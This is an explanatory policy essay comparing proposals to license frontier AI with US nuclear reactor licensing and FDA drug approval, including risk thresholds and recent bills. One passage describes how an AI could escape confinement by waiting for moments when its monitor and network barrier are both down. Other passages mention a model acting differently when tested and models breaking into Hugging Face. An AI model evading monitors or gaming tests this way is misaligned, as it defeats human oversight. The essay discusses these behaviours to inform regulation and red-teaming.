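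Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In a more detailed version of his analysis, he assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. This is almost the opposite of MIRI's plan, which would prevent anyone from training the system. Bostrom's plan needs the finished system to stay harmless while researchers study it, which MIRI doubts would happen.

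Bostrom also models a pause that depends on evidence. The decision-maker does not know at first whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The tests are poor at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but very dangerous systems keep failing. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is a conditional halt, but its release condition is much looser than the one campaigners want. Bostrom warns that it helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

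The best reply to Bostrom is about whom he counts. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left out the view that aims above all to reduce the risk of extinction, and that a final judgement would have to consider other important factors. His conclusion also depends on medical progress, since he accepts that a delay of 50 years might be reasonable if doctors could greatly slow ageing without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances.

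Supporters of a halt need to address the interests of people who are old or seriously ill now. Bostrom points out that these people gain the most from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old gains the most from a later one. A rule that puts the whole burden of proof on developers settles this conflict in favour of the young.

### Resilience instead of permission

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put less weight on prior permission. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and don't think estimates of the chance of extinction are sound enough to guide policy. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Governments would strengthen defences against hacking, for example, and require companies to report accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry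 that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

In the decision rule, resilience lowers the loss, L. If it cut L from 1,000 times the benefit to 10 times, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.1 to 9 per cent, and regulators could permit far more on the same evidence. It also helps even if no one agrees on p. But, as with Miotti's exploding factory, people can recover only from a failure they survive. Resilience works well against most of the harms AI has caused so far, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but it doesn't address the fear of extinction that motivates most proposals for a halt.

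### Where laws and bills put the burden

By late 2026, governments had mostly required developers to produce evidence without making them lose if it was unclear.

| Law or proposal | What developers must supply | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations and risk management for the largest models | The model can stay on sale |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | A published safety framework | The model can stay on sale |
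| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Code, data, weights and other information on request | The model can go on sale |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, reports and access for assessors | An emergency halt lapses |
| Data centre moratorium | Nothing | Construction stays halted |

The European law puts one burden of proof on developers. Developers of models above the law's compute threshold have extra duties unless they convince the European Commission that their model is an exception. But they don't need the Commission's approval to release the model, and the Commission has to justify having it withdrawn.

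The three American state laws require less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter federal rules, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A company required to publish a framework could comply by publishing a poor one and following it.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill contains no safety criteria that models must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could deploy a model that had done badly on every test. The department would report the risks and recommend ways to contain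 them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that models would have to meet "required safety criteria". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes the bill more accurately, as a duty to disclose information before deployment, and welcomes it as a foundation for later rules. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

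Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private assessors would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft sets fines for developers that obstruct the assessors or fail to report, but not for those that fall short of that level. Later regulations could, however, require developers to fix problems.

The draft puts the burden of proof on the government in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, which most of the proposed treaties do not do. The hearing is a weak check, however,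 because the Secretary decides its outcome and can appoint the officer who runs it. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

These emergency powers would also become the government's only legal way to stop a model over imminent catastrophic risk, and the limit would bind the president too. That would be a large change. ARI complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer in that position effectively carries the burden of proof without knowing what it has to prove.

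ARI's own plan has two opposite defaults. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. But if a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. An official with weak evidence could therefore halt work for longer by disputing a safeguard than by declaring an emergency.

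The data centre moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 covers centres that develop or run AI at scale, along with many other large facilities that draw more than 20 megawatts. It is the clearest of the proposals about what happens by default. Passing a law on AI safety wouldn't end the moratorium unless that law also "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Sanders's office says the safeguards must ensure that AI is "safe and effective", that workers share in the gains, and that AI doesn't raise electricity prices or harm the environment (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

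If Congress deadlocked, construction would stay frozen whatever evidence developers produced. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium even if none of its conditions had been met. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

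## Nuclear reactor licensing as a model

An American nuclear company has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with five commissioners, before it starts building a reactor and again before it starts the plant. If its evidence is unclear, it can't build, whereas a developer with unclear evidence can usually keep selling its model under current AI laws. People who want licences for frontier AI often cite the NRC system, and some have borrowed figures from it.

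### An applicant's route to a licence

TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates co-founded, wants to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It chose the older of the two main routes, with separate permissions to build and to operate. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the steps:

1. The company submits a safety analysis report. It covers the design, the site, various hypothetical accidents and the features that should prevent or limit them.
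2. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review. They then examine the site's geology, the design, the emergency plans and the company's technical qualifications, and publish a safety evaluation.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, does its own review and advises the commissioners. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards completed its report on TerraPower's construction permit in November 2025.
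4. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a hearing. Members of the public can make statements or ask to take part as full parties.
5. If the NRC grants a construction permit, the company starts building.
6. The company submits a final safety analysis report on the finished design and its operating procedures. The staff and the advisers review the plant again, and people whom the licence would affect can request another hearing. The company can run the reactor only once it has an operating licence.

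Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests the plant must pass and the criteria for passing them, and the company can't operate the plant until the NRC has verified the results. An applicant therefore knows years in advance what it will have to show, while an AI developer would know less under most of the proposed treaties.

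Under two-step licensing, the NRC can grant a construction permit while some safety questions are still open, if it has good reason to expect answers before the plant is finished. This is fairly safe because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. PauseAI also proposes two approvals, one before training and one before deployment, but a model can become dangerous between them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before any release. An AI regulator that copied the two steps would have to do its strictest review before training, when there is least to examine.

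### What the law asks for

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), must have "reasonable assurance" that a plant will provide it. Congress let the regulator decide what counts as adequate. According to an official NRC history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners decided in 1990 that they didn't need a general definition, because they judge each plant and site separately. The NRC presumes that a plant is safe enough if it complies with the regulations, but can demand more if it discovers a new hazard.

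In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rule changes proposed under a 2025 presidential order, the NRC still promises "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" while allowing more highly enriched fuel.

This standard requires less than proof, because "reasonable assurance" allows for some doubt and "adequate" allows for some harm. In the terms used for AI, a licensed reactor has been demonstrated safe, but not proven or guaranteed safe. Campaigners who want AI to meet the nuclear standard are therefore asking for less than the guarantee PauseAI wants.

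For about two decades, the regulator didn't estimate how much risk it was accepting, because it had no method for doing so until a 1975 study. Engineers instead made pessimistic assumptions about certain accidents and added several layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth.

Part of the burden of proof moves to the NRC once a plant has its licence. The agency can require an improvement beyond adequate protection only if it finds that the improvement would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. A similar rule for AI would make it harder to tighten a model's safeguards after release, when much of the evidence about the model becomes available.

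### How safe is safe enough?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better, and in 1986 the agency adopted two goals. People should bear no significant additional risk from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be no greater than from competing ways of generating electricity. The agency uses several figures to judge whether plants meet these goals:

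| Event | Limit or benchmark |
|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
| Death from cancer within 10 miles | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year |

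A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The United States has a little under 100 reactors, so if each exactly met the first benchmark, one would suffer core damage about once a century. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm the public, because a containment building should hold the radioactive material in. In a large early release, a significant amount escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

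The NRC mainly uses these figures to judge its own regulations and proposed changes to existing plants. They aren't conditions for a licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain for that. If a plant exceeds the benchmark for core damage, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that don't increase the risk.

The NRC also had to abandon a target it proposed in 1986, that a "large release" of radioactivity should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. It hadn't decided how much radioactivity was large. Its staff eventually found that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commissioners ended the work in 1993. Anyone who sets a numerical limit on "loss of control" of an AI will also have to define the term, which is much harder than defining a large release of radioactivity.

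### Working out the chance of a meltdown

The core damage figures come from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the faults that could start an accident, then draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system could work or fail.

Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump breaks down once in 100 years. A backup pump should then start, but it fails 1 time in 1,000. If the backup fails, an emergency tank should flood the core with water, but the tank fails 1 time in 100.

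| Backup pump | Emergency tank | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | About 1 in 100 a year | Core undamaged |
| Fails | Works | About 1 in 100,000 a year | Core undamaged |
| Fails | Fails | 1 in 10 million a year | Core damage |

The last figure comes from multiplying the three probabilities:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

A full assessment adds up many branches like this one, each starting with a leak, fire, power cut or earthquake. For ordinary parts, engineers can take failure rates from maintenance records.

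The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the pump and the tank's valves both depend on one power cable, which is dead 1 time in 10,000. The cable alone would lead to core damage about once in a million years, ten times as often as the tree predicts. A backup pump that is ten times more reliable would hardly help, because it would still depend on that cable.

### What the accident record shows

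The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the NRC's benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, about two cores should have been damaged. Leaving aside experimental plants and minor fuel damage, five have been, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The rate is one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000 if Fukushima counts once. Three accidents instead of the expected two could easily be bad luck, so the record is roughly consistent with the benchmark, although most of these reactors were never subject to American rules.

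The record fits less well with the lower figures that many plants calculate. Japanese utilities now estimate a core damage frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year for each of their operating reactors. They have improved those plants since 2011, so the estimates may be right. But by the 3/n rule for clean tests, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have to run for almost 700 years without core damage to confirm even 1 in 100,000.

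At both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, a single cause disabled several protections. Three Mile Island had several emergency pumps to supply its steam generators, but someone had left valves closed on both supply lines, probably after a test two days earlier. All the pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Meanwhile a relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling that was working. At Fukushima an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators or the equipment connecting them to the reactors. An event tree that treated the generators' failures as independent would have made losing them all look nearly impossible.

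Engineers have since added shared causes to their models, but they can include only the ones they think of. Some causes are institutional. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, even when everyone followed the formal procedures.

### Borrowing the numbers for AI

Kierans and colleagues consider civil nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the four industries they examine, and compare a meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI. They want developers to document their safety decisions in detail, and suggest a federal certificate linked to a cap on liability like the one American law gives nuclear operators. They don't propose a maximum acceptable risk, and they concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of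 a nuclear accident.

Scher and colleagues use the nuclear industry only as a comparison, but the Existential Risk Observatory took its limit on the risk of losing control of AI, 0.002 per cent (1 in 50,000) a year, directly from reactor safety. This limit falls between the NRC's benchmarks for core damage and for a large early release of radioactive material. However, those benchmarks are for much smaller disasters. The meltdown at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, whereas the Observatory fears that losing control of AI could kill everyone.

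Regulators usually require deadlier accidents to be less likely, but they disagree on how much less likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and industry. Someone drafting a rule that AI must be "as safe as other industries" could therefore choose from limits that differ by as much as a factor of 100,000.

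Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test for capabilities. Koessler and colleagues would use the risk threshold to set the capability threshold.

Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000, and experts put the chance without the model at 1 in 5,000. The experts divide an attack into stages, such as planning, obtaining the pathogen, growing it and releasing it. They estimate that a model that could guide a beginner through the growing stage would double the attackers' chance of success. That would raise the yearly risk to 2 in 5,000, an increase of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The capability threshold would therefore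 be below that level of help. The company would test the model against the threshold before release, and a model that crossed it would need stronger safeguards.

A risk limit fixed in advance stops a company from seeing an estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. It also lets a regulator treat hacking and biological weapons consistently. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and with so little data the company could probably find experts to supply them. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators check the estimates, or have different experts assess each stage without judging the total risk.

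Companies can also manipulate the starting point. If a company measures its model's added risk against a world that already contains its competitors' models, it can claim that the model adds very little. If every company does this, they may all use each other's models to justify releasing dangerous ones.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI risk estimates should inform decisions but are too unreliable to settle them alone. The NRC reached much the same view about reactors, for which it had far better data. In 1980 its advisers thought that earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make it difficult to show with very high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was much less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit for a widespread loss of control of AI is ten times lower than that figure.

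Researchers have since tried to calculate parts of the risk from AI. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues studied games in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. They estimated how often supervision would succeed when the stronger model was rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess. The estimate was about 52 per cent for debates, but only 9 to 14 per cent for the other three games, which involved deception, strategy and hidden flaws in code. No reactor regulator would accept a safety system that failed this often, but these estimates are for simple games, and nobody knows how to convert them into a yearly chance of catastrophe.

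### Where reactors and AI differ

A reactor engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, because thousands of similar valves have been in use for decades. AI has few recorded accidents, and a new model may fail in ways that older ones didn't. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know most about what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them, so neither can estimate the risk well alone.

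Engineers also understand reactor physics well enough to calculate the most heat and radioactive material an accident could release. This let early regulators work without probabilities, by assuming a severe accident and requiring reactors to be designed for it. Nobody can calculate a similar upper limit for a model that writes and runs its own programs. The harm wouldn't be local either, so a safety goal for people within 10 miles of a plant has no obvious equivalent.

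The most serious difference is that an AI, unlike a reactor part, could plan around its safeguards. Suppose a company confines an AI with a monitor that is down 0.1% of the time and a network barrier that is open 1% of the time. If these lapses are independent, both safeguards are down for about five minutes a year, and an escape attempt at a random moment would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But an AI that could tell when both were down would wait for those five minutes, so the event tree would underestimate the risk of escape even though its probabilities were correct.

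Nuclear regulators face this problem with saboteurs. The NRC specifies the kind of attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and possible help from an employee, and has teams stage mock attacks. It doesn't rely on an estimate of how often someone will attack. This approach is probably a better model for dealing with a scheming AI than the event tree is. A regulator could assume that the AI is trying to escape and have a red team look for a way out, though it would be hard to find one that could stand in for an AI more capable than people.

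### Did licensing stall nuclear power?

Opponents of AI licensing can point to how few reactors the United States has built. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says that only two reactors became operational in nearly 40 years under the licensing process the NRC has just overhauled. These must be the two at Vogtle in Georgia, the only ones to have started up with a combined licence. A few others were finished in that period under older permits.

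Reviews were slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, reported NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for the two-step route. The alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes many of the slowest stages to choices within the commission's control, such as the format of hearings and how much the advisory committee reviews.

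The anti-nuclear group NIRS replies that the NRC has never refused a licence to a utility that chose to finish its reactor. It adds that hearings exposed real safety defects, and that a few utilities cancelled their plants rather than pay to fix them. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a slow process can end a project without refusing it a licence. The absence of refusals may also worry supporters of a halt, who want a regulator that can refuse.

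Vogtle is better evidence that licensing wasn't the main obstacle. The NRC took about four years to approve the two reactors, and the builders then took more than eleven years to finish the first, at over twice the planned cost. Some of that delay came from getting design changes approved, but much of it came from poor planning and a contractor's bankruptcy. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from ordering new plants.

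Slow review is a stronger objection to licensing AI than to licensing reactors. A nuclear power station may run for 60 years, so a four-year review is short compared with its working life. Companies replace frontier models within months, so a four-year review would amount to a ban. Supporters of a halt might accept that for the most dangerous systems, but they should then defend it as a ban.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The first new rule, issued that November, removed procedural requirements that the agency considered redundant or inconsistent with the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In March 2026 the agency published Part 53, a licensing route for any type of reactor, which Congress had requested in 2019. Part 53 puts less emphasis on prescriptive design rules and has applicants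 support their safety case with risk estimates, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In May the NRC made its hearings more flexible through *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026).

The NRC's further proposals would let a company start building, under certain conditions, as soon as the agency accepts its application for review. They would also make it harder for the agency to demand changes to certain approved designs once construction begins, and would allow reactors in more populated areas if the benefits to society justify the risk. The agency estimates the changes would save it and the industry $1.86 billion.

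NRC (2026) describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety". Serious accidents are so rare that it will take many years of operation to find out whether that is true. The reforms kept the legal standard of adequate protection but changed what an applicant has to do to meet it. A president could loosen a licensing system for AI in the same way, without any new evidence that AI had become safer.

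## Drug approval as a model

In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were considering an executive order on new AI models. The order would let companies release them only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It doesn't require proof of safety, and many drugs it approves harm some of the people who take them.

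Drug approval may still suit AI better than reactor licensing does. Engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do before loading the fuel, but companies can only find out what a new molecule will do in a human body by giving it to a few people, and then to more.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has a compound that might prevent migraines. It tests the compound on cells and animals, then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials. The trials can begin after 30 days if an ethics board approves and the FDA does not object.

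| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work in a large comparison, and what are the rarer side effects? | 58% |
| Application | No new participants | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

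The numbers of participants are the FDA's. The success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group that studied the years 2011 to 2020. Multiplying them gives the share of drugs entering human trials that reach the market:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

The FDA approves most of the applications it receives because companies have already dropped most of the failures.

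The company pays for the trials and an application fee of more than $4 million. FDA scientists analyse the trial data themselves and often inspect the factory. They aim to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review. They then approve the drug for a stated use or tell the company in writing what is missing. After approval, the company must report serious side effects. The FDA can require new studies or warnings, or withdraw its approval.

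The FDA can also stop a trial with a "clinical hold", a small-scale conditional halt. It must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to decide whether the trial can resume. Few proposals to halt AI include a procedure this definite.

### "Substantial evidence" and acceptable risk

A 1938 law required drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but let them start selling after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling its distributor that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children.

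Congress changed the default in 1962, and a company now needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug. It must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the law defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims.

For decades the FDA took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two convincing trials, although it made exceptions, and in 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial plus other supporting evidence could be enough. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would become the default. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in a single trial. Its chance of passing two independent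 trials is

1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

Makary and Prasad argue that a better understanding of biology makes the second trial less necessary. As with the nuclear reforms, officials reduced the evidence they normally ask for without changing the legal standard.

The law doesn't say how safe a drug must be. The FDA weighs the harm against the benefit, so it might approve a drug with dangerous side effects for a deadly cancer but reject the same drug for migraines. A regulator that copied this for AI would have to consider a model's benefits, which few of the proposed halts require. Weighing harm against benefit would also be less fair for AI than for drugs. A patient who takes a drug gets the benefit along with the risk and can refuse both, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start may never have used the chatbot.

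### Why exposure grows in stages

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 100 people. If 50 people take it in phase 1, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one develops liver failure. If another 300 take it in phase 2, the chance of at least one case across both phases rises to 97 per cent. The company will probably discover the problem after three or four people have been harmed. If it had sold the drug to a million people without trials, about 10,000 would have had liver failure.

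Trials can miss rarer side effects. If a side effect occurs in 1 in 10,000 people, the chance of even one case among the first 3,350 is only 28 per cent, so it will probably appear after the drug goes on sale. Even then doctors may miss it if it looks like a common illness. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

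Small initial trials limit the harm a drug can do because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people exposed. One volunteer's liver failure doesn't spread to anyone else. A developer can likewise limit the harm from a chatbot's bad advice by starting with a few users. But an AI that escaped its developer's control could harm millions of people even if the test had only ten users. An AI might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

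### An AI model on the same route

Anthropic did something like a staged trial in spring 2026, when it gave its Mythos model to only a handful of partner companies because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. A regulator could make such stages compulsory:

| Drug | AI model | What the regulator might require |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Training | Results from smaller models and a plan for containment |
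| Phase 1 | Use by the developer's own staff | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and logs of what the model does |
| Phases 2 and 3 | Release to selected customers | Outside testing and reports of failures |
| Sale and monitoring | General release | Incident reports, with power to suspend the model |

The comparison with drug approval is weakest during development. A compound in a flask can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but an AI system can do harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

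Internal use is also a poor match for phase 1 trials, where volunteers start with a low dose. An AI company's staff may get the most capable version first, with fewer restrictions than customers will have, and may let it work on the company's own code. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next, which is closer to a gradual increase in dose.

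Another difference is that the FDA approves a drug for a particular use. Doctors can prescribe it for others, and about one American prescription in five is for a use the agency hasn't approved, but those uses are still medical. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, so no set of trials can cover them all. The FDA has managed to regulate AI where the use is narrow. Salvador (2024) notes in *Certified Safe* that the agency had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024.

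Unlike the molecule in a pill, AI models also change after approval, because developers update them frequently and customers connect them to new tools. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This is practical for a scanner that looks for tumours, because the manufacturer can test each update on the same task. For general models, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat the risk assessment whenever they learn something significant about what a model can do. But if a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies after a bad result.

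### What researchers say about an "FDA for AI"

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this kind of system approval regulation. A company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before the government lets it market a product. For AI, they consider requiring permission before a company trains a model, publishes its weights, or lets customers use it over the internet.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. They argued that these models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse, and models can spread quickly. Licences would accompany safety standards and a duty to tell regulators about large projects. A risk assessment could lead to full release, release with safeguards, or no release. They conceded that their definition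 of a frontier model, one that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, was too imprecise for a law.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define because one model can end up in thousands of applications. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and those harms may spread from one system or user to others. The developer, a business that adapts the model and the firm that runs it may also share responsibility for the result. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to an approval system later, but think governments should first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

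The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, drew a more favourable lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It stressed that drug approval produces information, because companies must run careful trials before they can sell a drug. The FDA learns far more this way than it could by investigating after an accident. The institute also asked what effectiveness would mean for AI. Effectiveness is fairly easy to define for software that reads X-rays, but there is no obvious definition for a general chatbot.

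Salvador wants governments to consider approval seriously, but only after some groundwork, which seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. Phase 3 trials are convincing because doctors already know how to tell whether a patient has recovered. An AI regulator that demanded trials today could refuse a model but would often lack a test good enough to justify its decision.

### What the US government has proposed

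The executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a few weeks after Hassett's remark, ruled out an FDA for AI. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Developers can volunteer a model for a security review of up to a month before release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Both periods are shorter than the FDA's ten-month review, which follows years of trials.

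The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American AI safety institute, would probably have handled compulsory reviews, but it is small. Federal News Network reported in May that it had carried out 40 evaluations. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, while the FDA spends around $7 billion a year. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an annual budget of up to $155 million for the centre, with at least as much again to set it up.

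Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls that kept two of Anthropic's models off the market until 1 July, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. Londoño (2026) calls the result a licensing system in disguise in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, as does the Center for American Progress. Londoño works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes FDA-style approval, but he thinks it would at least have rules, published reasons and a way to appeal. He writes that nobody knows what made Anthropic's models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

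Some members of Congress want AI products to require formal approval. The data centre moratorium text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders would allow construction to resume only once the law requires the federal government to "review and approve" AI products before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Unlike an approval requirement, a power to block lets a model go on sale if officials do nothing, as drugs could before 1962.

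Anthropic's draft bill is even further from drug approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies could pay the independent evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but the FDA's scientists then check the data.

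No federal proposal to require evaluation before release had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Legal obstacles in the United States

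Mark and Scher conclude that only Congress can create an approval system for AI. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. No existing agency has that permission for general AI models. The standards institute that houses the testing centre can publish standards but can't penalise companies that ignore them.

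Even with a new law, the agency would be slow to issue its rules. The White House can take 90 days to review a major proposal, the public usually gets up to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take 240 days, or 360 if the subject is complex enough for a 180-day comment period, not counting drafting. Developers could replace their models before the rules for testing them took effect. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should.

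Free speech is a less predictable problem, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training methods that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to treat text a person produces with a model as that person's speech.

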